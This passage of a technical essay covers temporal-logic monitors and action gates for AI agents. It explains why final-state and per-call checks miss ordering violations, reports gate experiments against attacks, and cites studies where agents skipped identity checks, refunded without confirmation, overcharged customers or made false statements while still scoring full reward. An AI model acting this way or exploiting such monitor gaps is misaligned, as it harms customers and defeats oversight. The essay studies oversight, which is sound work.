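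A later version, described in *BDDs on the run*, reclaims memory by automatically removing data values that can no longer affect the verdict. Under the single-use rule, for example, a file that the owner approved and the agent then deleted is equivalent to a file that never appeared in the run, so the monitor doesn't need to store its name. The monitor must still store the name of a permanently prohibited file, because that name can affect the verdict until the run ends.

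Both tools base their verdicts on the prefix they have read. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) studies anticipatory monitors, which also take every possible continuation into account. In its example, an agent must always bookmark the cheapest concert ticket it has been offered, and the property requires it to settle on a particular 100-euro ticket. Once the agent bookmarks a cheaper ticket, it can't return to the 100-euro one without breaking its rule. An anticipatory monitor reports the failure immediately, while an ordinary monitor may report it only at the end of the run. Anticipation gives no earlier warning for approval rules, because until the agent makes an unapproved deletion, it can still comply by deleting nothing more.

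### Changing the rule during a run

An owner may want to tighten or relax a rule while an agent is working. Stopping the old monitor and running a new one over the whole trajectory is simple, but it requires a complete record and may take a long time. Hublet and colleagues ask when a monitor can instead switch to a new policy using only the information it has stored.

Shortening the notification deadline from 30 days to 15 is always possible because the monitor already tracks how long each notification has been due. Some other changes fail because the old monitor didn't store the necessary information. A monitor for "Once (P or Q)" can't switch to "Once P" because its single bit doesn't show which event occurred. The logically equivalent formula "(Once P) or (Once Q)" allows the switch because its monitor has a separate bit for each half. The way a rule is written can therefore determine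 whether it can be changed later.

A change is impossible without the record if two prefixes leave the old monitor with the same stored information but require different information in the new one. Suppose the owner starts with the rule that any earlier approval is enough, then decides in the middle of a run that each approval covers only one deletion. The old monitor has the same bits after *approve* as after *approve*, *delete*, but the new rule permits a deletion next only in the first case. The opposite change is also impossible without the record, because the single-use monitor has the same bits after *read* as after *approve*, *delete*, but only the second prefix contains an approval.

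A monitor can shorten its time window but not lengthen it. For example, one that discards approvals after 24 hours can switch to a 12-hour limit, but not to a 48-hour one, because it may already have discarded an approval from 30 hours ago.

Hublet and colleagues proved that a program can always decide whether a given switch to a new monitor is possible. For past-time logic without clock times, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed is polynomial in the length of the formulas, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Time windows make the problem much harder. Hublet and colleagues leave a practical method for computing the new monitor's stored values, and an implementation in existing tools, to future work.

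If a switch is impossible and no record exists, the new monitor has to start from the empty prefix. This is safe for approval rules, though the owner must approve everything again, but it is dangerous for permanent prohibitions. For example, a monitor that restarts after the auditor has closed the accounts begins with Never *audit_closed* set to true, so it would let the agent modify them.

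## Which properties the operators can express

Past-time formulas work well for requirements about what must or must not have happened by the time an agent acts. They work less well for requirements about what must eventually happen, and they cannot express some requirements at all. The usual way to sort requirements into these groups starts with the difference between safety and liveness.

### Safety and liveness

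A property is the set of trajectories that meet some requirement. In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties ("nothing bad happens") from liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). Alpern and Schneider gave both exact definitions in *Defining Liveness* (1985).

Write α for a finite prefix, β for a continuation, and αβ for the two joined together. The prefix α is a bad prefix for a property P if αβ is outside P for every β. Then:

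- P is a safety property exactly when every trajectory outside P has a bad prefix.
- P is a liveness property exactly when no prefix is bad, so that every α has some β with αβ in P.

"First come, first served" is a safety property. Its bad prefixes are those in which a later request was served before an earlier one, and nothing that happens afterward can undo this. "Every request is eventually served" is a liveness property, because a request may still be served no matter how long it has waited.

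Alpern and Schneider use only infinite sequences and treat a program that stops as repeating its final state forever. If the atoms describe events, a run that ends with an approved deletion would then repeat the deletion and break the single-use rule. Extending the run with idle steps instead, at which no atom is true, avoids the problem.

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. For a property P, the safety property is the set of all trajectories without a bad prefix for P, and the liveness property is P plus all trajectories that have one. Only the members of P are in both sets. The second set is a liveness property because a prefix that is not bad has a continuation in P, and every continuation of a bad prefix is in the set.

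The strong version of the approval rule, (not *delete*) Until *approve*, splits into a safety property that forbids deletions before the first approval and a liveness property that requires an approval at some point.

### Conditions that hold at every step

If a rule contains only past-time operators, Always (rule) is a safety property. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a trajectory violates Always (rule). Then the rule is false at some step t.
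2. The value of the rule at step t depends only on the prefix that ends at t.
3. Every continuation of that prefix has the same first t steps, so the rule is false at step t there too.
4. No continuation satisfies Always (rule), so the prefix is bad.

A past-time formula evaluated only at the last step may behave differently. For example, the formula Once *approve* is false after *read* but true after *read*, *approve*. It has no bad prefix, because the owner can always approve later, so it is a liveness property. The approval rule without its outer Always is also a liveness property, because one harmless step after any violation makes it true.

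A good prefix is the opposite of a bad prefix, since every continuation of it satisfies the property. The next table shows whether the verdict can become final for each of four formulas, evaluated at the last step.

| Formula | Can a violation be final? | Can satisfaction be final? |
|---|---|---|
| Always (if *delete* then Once *approve*) | yes | yes |
| Always (if *delete* then ((not *revoke*) Since *approve*)) | yes | no |
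| Once *approve* | no | yes |
| (not *revoke*) Since *approve* | no | no |

The second formula has no good prefix because the owner may still revoke the approval and the agent may then delete a file.

The converse, a deeper result, is that every safety property expressible in linear temporal logic (LTL) can be written as Globally φ, where φ contains only past-time operators. This normal form is associated with Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli. In *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) credit the theorem to Chang, Manna and Pnueli, who built on results by Zuck.

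Such a form should exist because a trajectory satisfies a safety property exactly when none of its prefixes is bad, and "the prefix so far is not bad" is a statement about the past. It is harder to show that past-time operators can always express that statement if the original property is expressible in LTL.

In *Shielded FOND*, Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues use the normal form to give safety requirements to a planning program. In one example, a cleaning robot may not leave a room until the room is completely clean. In past-time form, this is Always (if *leave* then Once *clean*), provided the robot cleans the room only once. If the room can get dirty again, the rule has to specify whether an earlier cleaning still counts.

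### The same rule in future-time logic

The future-time version of the simplest approval rule is:

((not *delete*) Until *approve*) or Globally (not *delete*)

This Until formula is equivalent to Always (if *delete* then Once *approve*). If a trajectory has no deletions, both formulas are true. If the first deletion is at step d, both require an approval at step d or earlier. Later deletions make no difference, because Once *approve* stays true after the first approval and the Until formula places no condition on the steps after that approval.

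With *W* for weak Until, this formula becomes (not *delete*) W *approve*. The version for revocable approvals, with one event per step, is:

((not *delete*) W *approve*) and Globally (if *revoke* then ((not *delete*) W *approve*))

If each approval also covers only one deletion, the rule needs a third clause that, after each deletion, forbids another until the next approval.

The past-time and future-time versions differ only in the length of their formulas and in convenience. Artale and colleagues recall that the two logics define the same properties on non-empty finite trajectories. Every future-time formula evaluated at the first step has a past-time counterpart with the same verdict at the last step, and vice versa.

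### How much shorter one form can be

Markey (2003) showed in *Temporal Logic with Past is Exponentially More Succinct* that some properties have short formulas in LTL with both past and future operators but need exponentially long ones in LTL with future operators only. Artale and colleagues proved a similar result for finite trajectories and formulas with past operators only.

Suppose an agent can change ten on/off settings on a server, with atoms s₁ to s₁₀ for their current values. The requirement is that at some step after the first, all ten settings are back at their original values together. The formula Previous true is false only at the first step, so "not Previous true" identifies that step. Call it *first*. The past-time formula is:

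Once (Previous true and, for each i from 1 to 10, sᵢ has the same value as Once (*first* and sᵢ))

The past-time formula has one clause per setting. A straightforward future-time formula needs a separate case for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of settings at the first step. It can't check each setting separately, because the ten settings might return to their original values at different times rather than all at once.

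This growth is unavoidable. Suppose a future-time formula φ expresses the requirement for n settings. Because φ looks only at the current step and later ones, Eventually φ means that some two steps have the same settings, and its negation means that no two do. A finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) that checks the negation must track which of the 2ⁿ combinations have already appeared, which takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. Any future-time formula can be turned into an automaton at most exponentially larger than the formula, so the length of φ must be exponential in n.

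The published proof applies this state count to the property without the negation. This doesn't work, because a much smaller automaton can recognize that property if it is allowed to guess which step will be repeated. Applying the count to the negated property repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

Artale and colleagues also showed that future-time formulas can be exponentially shorter. Reading a trajectory backwards turns each past-time operator into its future-time counterpart without changing the formula's length. The reversed server requirement is that the settings at the last step match those at some earlier step. This has a short future-time formula, but a past-time monitor has to store every combination of settings that has appeared. A monitor needs only one bit per temporal operator, so a past-time formula for ten settings must contain at least 1,024 temporal operators.

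*Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2002) adds an operator called Now, which makes a formula ignore everything before the current step. A rule-writer could use it to make a rule start afresh with each new session. Now makes some formulas exponentially shorter than they would be with only the ordinary past and future operators, but verifying them can take exponential memory.

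### Translating future-time rules

Organisations may have future-time rules that they want to translate into past-time monitors. This translation is called pastification. For LTL on finite traces, the best known general method can produce a formula of triply exponential size, roughly 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) for an input of length n.

Artale, Geatti and colleagues, in *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]*, improved on this in 2026 for two restricted languages, one with only the temporal operators Next and Eventually and the other with only Next and Globally. Their algorithm takes singly exponential time for both. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, because even the shortest translations of some inputs are exponentially long.

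The main idea can be seen in a small example. This formula means that an approval occurs and that a deletion and a report both follow it, in either order:

Eventually (*approve* and Eventually *delete* and Eventually *report*)

The algorithm doesn't list the possible orders. It splits the formula into "an approval with a deletion after it" and "an approval with a report after it". The two parts could refer to different approvals, but the earlier approval then serves for both. The algorithm reverses each part and requires both to be true at some step:

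Eventually (Once (*delete* and Once *approve*) and Once (*report* and Once *approve*))

The exponential growth comes from "or", because the algorithm must multiply out the alternatives before separating the parts. For the language with Globally, it translates the formula's negation.

The splitting step fails for Until because two Until conditions that must start at the same step could start at different steps after the split, and choosing the earlier start might break one of them. The approval rule needs a form of Until, so it is outside both restricted languages. However, it has at most two nested temporal operators, and Artale and colleagues note that such formulas have past-time versions of polynomial size. They also note that these formulas include all the patterns of DECLARE, a rule language from process mining, and the trajectory constraints of the planning language PDDL.

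### Are past operators necessary?

One can argue against using past-time operators because they add no expressive power to future-time logic, the patterns that engineers use most are easy to translate into it, and many tools and catalogues already use it. Requirements such as "every request gets an answer" are also easier to read in future-time form.

The practical arguments for past operators concern how much computation a formula requires as well as its length. Bonassi and colleagues point out that when actions can have several possible outcomes, planning is much easier with past-time goals than with future-time goals on finite traces. The problem is EXPTIME-complete (exponential time) for past-time goals and 2EXPTIME-complete (doubly exponential time) for future-time goals. Markey (2004) found that adding past operators doesn't increase the theoretical complexity of verification, even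 in small fragments of the logic.

Bonassi and colleagues also compared three ways of using a past-time safety requirement during planning. A planner that treats the requirement as part of the goal wastes time on plans that have already violated it. The second method stops exploring a plan after a violation, and the third excludes the violating action in advance. Both were much more effective than the first in their experiments.

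Past operators are useful for approval rules mainly because the rules tend to change. If an owner decides that edits should also cancel approvals, the past-time formula needs one more term, while the future-time version needs another clause that repeats the ban on deletions. A team that only checks finished runs against simple precedence rules could reasonably use either form.

### What the operators cannot express

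**Something must eventually happen.** "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property, so no past-time condition on each step can express it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows that monitoring such a property on an unending run never gives a definite answer. After any prefix, payments could stay unconfirmed forever, violating the property, or every payment could be confirmed, satisfying it.

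If the run has ended, a past-time formula can give the answer at the last step. With one event per step, it is:

not ((not *confirm*) Since *pay*)

The formula is false exactly when some payment has no later confirmation. Its verdict is meaningful only after the run ends, because a missing confirmation may still arrive before then. A deadline also solves this problem, by turning the requirement into a safety property. If every payment must be confirmed within 24 hours, a violation is final once the 24 hours are up.

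Suppose an agent must save its work at every even step and may also save at odd steps. In 1983, Pierre Wolper used a condition of this type to show that temporal logic cannot express some simple regular patterns.

For past-time logic, the proof follows from the way a monitor works. Consider a run in which the agent saves at every step. On this run, the value of any past-time formula eventually stops changing:

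- Atoms have the same value throughout, and combining settled formulas with "and", "or" or "not" gives a settled formula.
- If φ has settled, Previous φ settles one step later.
- If φ and ψ have settled, φ Since ψ is true from then on if ψ is true, false if both are false, and keeps its last value if only φ is true.

Suppose the agent saves at each of the first n steps and reads a file at step n+1. The verdict at step n+1 depends only on the current atoms and the values from step n. If n is large enough, those values no longer change as n grows, so the verdict is the same for n and n+1. But the agent breaks the rule exactly when the read comes at an even step, so one of the two verdicts is wrong.

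The operators can express the stricter rule that the agent saves at all even steps and no others, as Always (*save* has the same value as Previous (not *save*)), because the saves themselves then show whether a step is odd or even. For the original rule, a monitor needs one extra bit that flips at every step. Finite automata can keep such a bit, and Alpern and Schneider mention in *Recognizing safety and liveness* (1987) that Büchi automata, which read infinite sequences, are more expressive than most temporal logics. Adding an atom that is true at even steps also makes the original rule expressible.

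**Comparing several runs.** A formula accepts or rejects each run separately, so it cannot express a requirement whose violation shows only when runs are compared. Suppose an agent writes a public report that must not depend on a confidential salary file. In one run the salary is low and the report reads "approved", and in another the salary is high and the report reads "rejected". An agent that always writes "approved" could produce the first run, and an agent that always writes "rejected" could produce the second. Both agents ignore the file, so a formula that accepts every compliant agent must accept both runs. It therefore also accepts an agent that produces both runs and reveals the salary. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of single runs, so this requirement is not a property in their sense.

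A past-time formula can identify runs that contain an unapproved deletion, but it cannot express the claim that at most 1% of runs contain one. Checking that claim requires counting those runs and estimating the rate separately. Probabilistic model checking handles such claims directly, using a model that assigns probabilities to the possible steps.

### What a check before each action can enforce

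A property that a logic can express may not be enforceable. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can intervene only by stopping a program can enforce only safety properties. If a property isn't a safety property, some run violates it without having a bad prefix, so every prefix of that run also begins some compliant run. Wherever the monitor stopped the violating run, it would also stop a compliant one.

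*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, preprint, July 2026) adapts this result to gates for AI agents. A gate receives each action the agent proposes and can allow, block or replace it. It enforces a policy if it is both sound and transparent. Sound means that the actions it lets through never form a bad prefix. Transparent means that if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the gate lets all of them through unchanged.

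According to Theorem 1 of the preprint, such a gate exists for a non-empty policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise bad prefixes. The proof in one direction is a description of the gate, which blocks any action that would create a bad prefix. Compliant runs never contain a bad prefix, so the gate never blocks them.

For the other direction, suppose that the policy isn't a safety property. Then some infinite run violates the policy even though every prefix of that run is also the start of a compliant run. At each step, the history is the same as in a compliant run, so a transparent gate must allow the next action. The gate therefore allows the whole run, which means it isn't sound. The same argument applies to gates that replace actions or decide at random.

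Rules of the form Always (if *delete* then *condition*) pass this test, since they are safety properties and checking them takes only a few stored bits. Ray's gates may also keep a counter for each recipient or resource, so the theorem covers policies that plain past-time logic can't express, such as a daily limit on the money sent to any one recipient.

More powerful rule languages can make rules harder to analyse in advance. If a policy can use two counters that go both up and down, no program can decide in general whether the policy ever blocks anything. Ray identifies a smaller language, in which counters only go up, that makes this question decidable. The smaller language can still express spending caps and bans on sending anything after access has been revoked.

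Proposition 1 deals with the payment example. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow or block it before anyone can know whether a confirmation will follow. Blocking it interferes with the compliant run *pay*, *confirm*. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money is gone and the policy is violated.

An edit automaton, which can hold actions back and release them later, enforces this policy by keeping each payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrives. This works only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment having gone through, so it could work for a manager's confirmation but not for a receipt from the recipient. If the confirmation can come first, the requirement could be rewritten as the safety rule "if *pay* then Once *confirm*".

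These results depend on strong assumptions. The atoms must always be correct. Actions must be irreversible, and transparency must hold at every step, so a gate fails even if it only delays a compliant payment. A blocked action must also have no effect. Ray notes that this assumption leaves out the delay that a block causes, the agent's memory of the block and any attempts to retry.

In Ray's experiments, a language model supplied the judgements and the agent could react to a block. On 949 test cases with attacks, a gate based on a 3-billion-parameter model reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate based on a 7-billion-parameter model blocked only 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the reduction from 45 was not statistically significant.

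In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3-billion-parameter gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, and in a few cases the new proposals allowed an attack to succeed.

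## Why the final state cannot decide these properties

The final state of a run cannot show whether an approval came before a deletion unless that state includes a record of their order.

### Two runs with the same ending

Suppose the state of the shared drive consists of the files in the folder and an undated record of whether the owner has approved deletions. In run A, the owner approves and the agent then deletes the only file. In run B, the agent deletes the file and the owner approves afterwards.

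| | At the start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: *approve*, *delete* | file present, no approval | file present, approval | file gone, approval |
| Run B: *delete*, *approve* | file present, no approval | file gone, no approval | file gone, approval |

A final-state predicate is a test that reads only the last state. The argument against using one for the approval rule has three premises:

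1. A final-state predicate gives the same verdict to any two trajectories that end in the same state.
2. Runs A and B end in the same state.
3. The rule Always (if *delete* then Once *approve*) accepts run A and rejects run B.

Both runs end in this same state, so a final-state predicate gives them the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. Therefore no final-state predicate can express the rule, whether the test is a database query, a script or a person looking through the folder.

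The other approval rules also have pairs of runs that end in the same state. With revocable approvals, the runs *approve*, *delete*, *revoke* and *approve*, *revoke*, *delete* both end with the file gone and the approval revoked, but only the second breaks the rule. With single-use approvals, the final state would not be enough even if it counted events. The runs *approve*, *delete*, *approve*, *delete* and *approve*, *approve*, *delete*, *delete* both end with two approvals and two deletions, but only the second breaks the rule.

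Rules about states have the same problem. Suppose the rule is Always *backup*, where *backup* is true when a backup of the folder exists just after the current event. In one run, the agent reads two files and leaves the backup alone. In another, it removes the backup and then restores an identical copy. Both runs end with the same files and the same backup, but the second violates the rule at its first step. If the disk had failed before the agent restored the backup, the owner would have lost the folder. Similarly, an agent could make a private folder public for a minute and then private again, which violates Never *public*.

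### Testing each call separately

Another simple test checks each tool call by itself, using only the tool's name and arguments. Runs A and B contain the same *delete* call, so the test gives the same verdict in both. If it allows the call, it misses the violation in run B, and if it blocks the call, it rejects the approved deletion in run A. Adding a final-state test doesn't help, because the two runs consist of the same events and end in the same state.

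*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) illustrates this with four short runs, each of which breaks a different rule although every call in it also occurs in a compliant run. The rules are:

- The agent may issue a refund only after a policy check.
- Nobody may modify a file after an anti-money-laundering check.
- The agent may make at most two transfers.
- The agent must get a new confirmation before it sends anything after reading untrusted content.

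A guard that checks each call in isolation misses all four violations, while the paper's own monitor, ContrAgent, detects them and accepts the compliant run. The guard fails by construction, so the comparison demonstrates the argument but doesn't measure how often such violations occur.

The formula given for the fourth rule is also weaker than its description. It forbids sending until the first confirmation and has no condition on untrusted content, so it would accept a run in which the agent gets a confirmation, reads a planted instruction and then sends a message.

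A test that reads the state just before each call works better than one that reads only the final state. In run B, the state before the deletion contains no approval, so the test can block the call. Many permission systems work this way. But the state must contain everything the condition depends on. For single-use approvals, the note would also have to show whether the agent has already used the approval.

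### When the state contains the past

The second premise is open to objection because real systems often store more than an undated note. If the drive logs the time of each approval and deletion, runs A and B end in different states, and a final-state predicate can evaluate the formula on the log.

A final-state predicate can tell the two runs apart without a full log if the state contains the bits that a monitor would store, including *ok*, which records whether the rule has held so far. Run A then ends with *ok* true and run B with *ok* false, so the predicate only has to read that bit.

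Computer scientists call such additions history variables. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017), a guide for engineers who use the specification language TLA+, explains that they record information about a system's past behaviour. They are a kind of auxiliary variable, which leaves the behaviour of the system's real variables unchanged. Abadi and Lamport used auxiliary variables in 1991 to prove that a detailed system correctly implements a more abstract description. Such a proof relates each detailed state to an abstract one, and the ordinary state sometimes lacks the information needed to do this.

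A proof can use an auxiliary variable that no program ever computes, but an evaluator who wants to read *ok* after a run needs a program that updated it at every step. That program is a monitor, so this kind of final-state test still depends on observing the run step by step.

Researchers in automated planning met the same problem with rewards. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of decision-making in which an action's effects and reward depend only on the current state and the action. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that people often want to reward behaviour over time, such as responding to a request within a certain number of steps. An MDP can represent such rewards if its states contain enough history, but designing them by hand is often difficult. Their algorithm automatically converts rewards written as temporal logic formulas into an equivalent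 MDP whose states include this history.

In the shared-drive example, the original state has two yes-or-no parts, whether the file exists and whether the owner has approved, so there are four combinations. Adding *ok* gives at most eight. Each further bit can double the number again, which slows planning methods that go through the states one by one. In a second paper, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) instead added the history as separate "temporal variables", which let them use planning methods that exploit the structure of the problem. In many cases, this was considerably faster than the earlier approaches.

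Whether the final state can decide a rule therefore depends on what the state records. A correct final-state predicate exists exactly when no trajectory that satisfies the rule ends in the same state as one that violates it. If two such trajectories share a final state, any predicate gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them. Otherwise, the predicate can accept a state whenever the trajectories that end in it satisfy the rule.

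One could also object that run B did no harm, since the owner eventually approved the deletion. An owner who is content with that could instead require only that an approval exist by the end of the run, which the final state can decide. But this rule allows the agent to delete the file before the owner answers, and if the owner then refuses, the file is already gone.

### Violations that leave a mark

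Even a final state without a log shows some violations. If the agent deletes the file and the owner never approves, the run ends with the file gone and no approval, and no compliant run could end that way. If the agent pays the wrong person and can't get the money back, the account balances show it. In general, a violation is detectable from the final state if no later event can bring the system back to a state that a compliant run could also reach.

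An ordering error can show up in the final state if the tools enforce the order. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a shop customer who wants to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of hiking boots from the same order. If only one of the two requests is possible, the customer prefers the exchange. Runs by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both contained the expected calls, so both passed the benchmark's check of the agent's actions. But the tools reject calls whose preconditions don't hold, and only o4-mini's run ended with the correct database.

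Reading usually leaves no mark, because it doesn't change what it reads. A rule about what an agent may or must read therefore needs a record of its calls. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, scores agents that answer questions about a simulated company, using both the answer and the recorded searches. If an agent claims that nobody wrote a report on an incident, it must first have looked in all the places where such a report could be. As a past-time rule, this is:

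Always, for every required place x: if *claim_absence* then Once *search*(x)

Another type of question asks what a particular employee could have known on a certain date, so the agent may use only documents the employee could open at that time. Flynt calls a true answer "state-invalid correct" if the agent reached it from evidence it wasn't allowed to use, or without the required searches.

The worked examples in *GroundEval* show that an LLM judge can give a false answer a high score, which is a narrower point than this definition suggests. In one, the agent denied that a page existed without having opened it, and two LLM judges who saw only the question and the response scored it 0.90 and 0.85. The page did exist, so comparing the answer with the truth would have caught the error. The agent's answers in the other two examples were also wrong, so the examples don't show how often agents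 reach true answers by forbidden routes.

### What a log must guarantee

A log can replace the full trajectory for checking a rule only if the log differs between any run that satisfies the rule and any run that violates it. This requires four things.

The log has to contain every relevant event, including deletions by shell command. Flynt notes that *GroundEval* doesn't always meet this condition. Evidence placed in the agent's prompt in advance doesn't appear in the recorded calls, so the scoring can't take it into account.

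Second, the log has to preserve the order of events. If it rounds times to the nearest second, an approval and a deletion within the same second may have the same timestamp. If two computers write the entries and one clock is slow, run B can look like run A. Having a single program number the entries consecutively avoids both problems, if that program receives the events in the order they happened.

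Third, new entries must not replace old ones. Many databases have a field such as "last approved at", which stores only the latest time. In the run *approve*, *delete*, *approve*, the second approval overwrites the first, so the field shows only an approval after the deletion. A final-state test would wrongly report a violation.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the log. Otherwise it could delete a file and then add a backdated approval, and run B would again end in the same state as run A.

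### How benchmarks compare databases

Many benchmarks for tool-using agents score the final state. In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer whom another language model simulates, and it reads and changes a database through tools. For each task, the benchmark's designers specified the correct changes to the database, which determine a target database. The reward is:

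r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets either full reward or none.

The successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom company and lets the simulated customer use tools. Like τ-bench, it compares the final database and the agent's messages with annotations. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), τ-bench supports additional checks of the agent's actions, but the main reward omits them in most tasks.

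Comparing databases allows an agent to look up orders in any sequence, ask extra questions or correct its own mistakes, as long as it reaches the target state. The comparison also takes little compute and gives the same result each time. But the airline's policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any financial action, and the customer gives it in the conversation, so the comparison can't check it.

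Some benchmarks test more than the end result. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports that ToolSandbox checks for intermediate milestones and forbidden events during the run. AppWorld tests the state to check that the agent completed the task and made no unintended changes. Tests on the state would detect a missing backup, but not that the agent had removed a backup and then restored it.

### Violations behind perfect scores

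Three studies from 2026 examined how much outcome scoring misses. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check recorded runs against them. They applied it to 424 τ²-bench runs by three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full reward in 58 of its 140 runs, and AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of those 58 (83%).

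This number is a weak measure of harm. Of the 723 violations that AgentPex found in Claude's runs, 449 (62%) were messages that contained both text for the customer and a tool call, which the instructions prohibited. In one run with full reward, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flights. Its violations were four such messages, some overly polite or subjective remarks, and a failure to look up the bookings again afterwards. The second lookup was a step in a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task, not a requirement in the instructions.

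Sharma and colleagues report the 449 violations "across 128/140 Claude traces". This could mean that 128 runs contained a message of this type, or that 128 runs contained a violation of any kind. If the first reading is right, at least 46 of the 48 runs contained such a message, because only 82 of the 140 runs had less than full reward.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, from 2024, and it accounted for most of the violations for combining text with calls. GPT-4.1 had 29 such violations and o4-mini had none.

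More seriously, o4-mini changed a customer's account in 7 instances without first verifying the customer's identity, which violates a rule of the form Always (if *change_account* then Once *authenticate*). AgentPex found no such violations by the other two models. Yet o4-mini had the best average score for following rules about the order of actions, 80.6 out of 100 compared with 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude. The average was misleading because it combined skipped authentication with harmless formatting mistakes.

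The second study used more recent models. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it gets full reward but fails at least one of six further checks. These cover whether the agent:

- followed the policy in its actions
- described the policy correctly
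- reported data correctly
- did what it claimed to do
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions

GPT-5 served as the judge, including for its own runs.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate with all six checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
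| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra checks changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral had more successes than Kimi but fewer clean ones.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline domain and confirmed 124 of them, so the judge probably didn't invent the violations. They didn't check runs that the judge had passed, which means their review doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Some of the confirmed cases weren't the agent's fault. In several, the simulated customer agreed to an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out.

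Most of the errors had nothing to do with the order of events. Of the 178 errors in the three models' airline cases, 95 (53%) were false statements about the policy or the data, such as a wrong departure time, and only 50 (28%) were actions or decisions that broke the policy. A past-time formula can forbid false statements only if another method first identifies them.

But a few cases match the pair of runs on the shared drive. In two of Kimi's runs, a customer who was changing a flight asked for the refund on a travel certificate and confirmed this. The system rejected the certificate, and the agent sent the refund to a gift card without asking again. The target database also had the refund on the gift card, so both runs got full reward. They violate the rule:

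Always, for every payment method x: if *refund*(x) then Once *confirm*(x)

In a run by Mistral, a customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, but the agent charged $209. The final database was again identical to the target. An agent that had stated the right price and waited for a "yes" would have produced the same database, so comparing databases cannot distinguish the two runs.

### Faults with known answers

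In both of these studies, a language model decided what counted as a violation. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoided this by creating the violations deliberately. Its test set has 400 runs at a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. In 100 of them, a script follows the written procedure. Each of the other 300 has exactly one fault of a known type, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, which the refund tool doesn't enforce.

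In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the customer's case still ended with the right refund or the right referral to a human, so a comparison of final states would miss all 175. This share follows from the design of the test set and doesn't estimate how often real agents make such mistakes. In the 50 runs without an eligibility check, the outcome depended on how much the customer was owed. In half of them, the customer was entitled to the full price, so the refund was correct despite the skipped check. In the other half, the shop should have deducted a fee, and the agent refunded too much.

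Mohammadi also tested an LLM judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The judge had less information than a comparison of databases, which would at least have caught the 125 faults that changed the outcome. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, and the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the corresponding correct runs exactly as often. It received the same input for both runs in each pair, so its verdicts couldn't depend on the fault.

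When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. In 41 of 50 runs, it missed an invented promise to the customer, such as that a courier would collect the item the next morning.

An ordinary program with eight rules did well too. One rule requires a successful eligibility check before any refund, and the program caught all 50 violations of it. But it missed the runs where the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, because no rule required the agent to read the policy. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's whole sequence of calls. It caught all 50 of these faults and raised no false alarms on the script's correct runs.

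The ninth rule failed when a language model, rather than the script, ran the support desk. The eight original rules passed 47 of the model's 60 runs, and the ninth flagged 27 of those 47. In 25 of the flagged runs, the agent referred the case to a human more than once, in 17 it referred the case without checking eligibility, and in 2 it looked up the customer twice. A version of the rule that allowed extra calls still flagged the 17. But the written procedure requires the eligibility check before the agent moves any money, and referring a case to a human doesn't move any.

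The ninth rule accepts only one of the correct ways to do the job, which is the problem that final-state scoring was meant to avoid. The past-time rule Always (if *refund* then Once *eligible*) restricts only refunds, so it accepts repeated lookups and referrals. It rejects the full-price refunds made without a check, which a comparison of final states would miss.

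## Agent systems that check temporal rules

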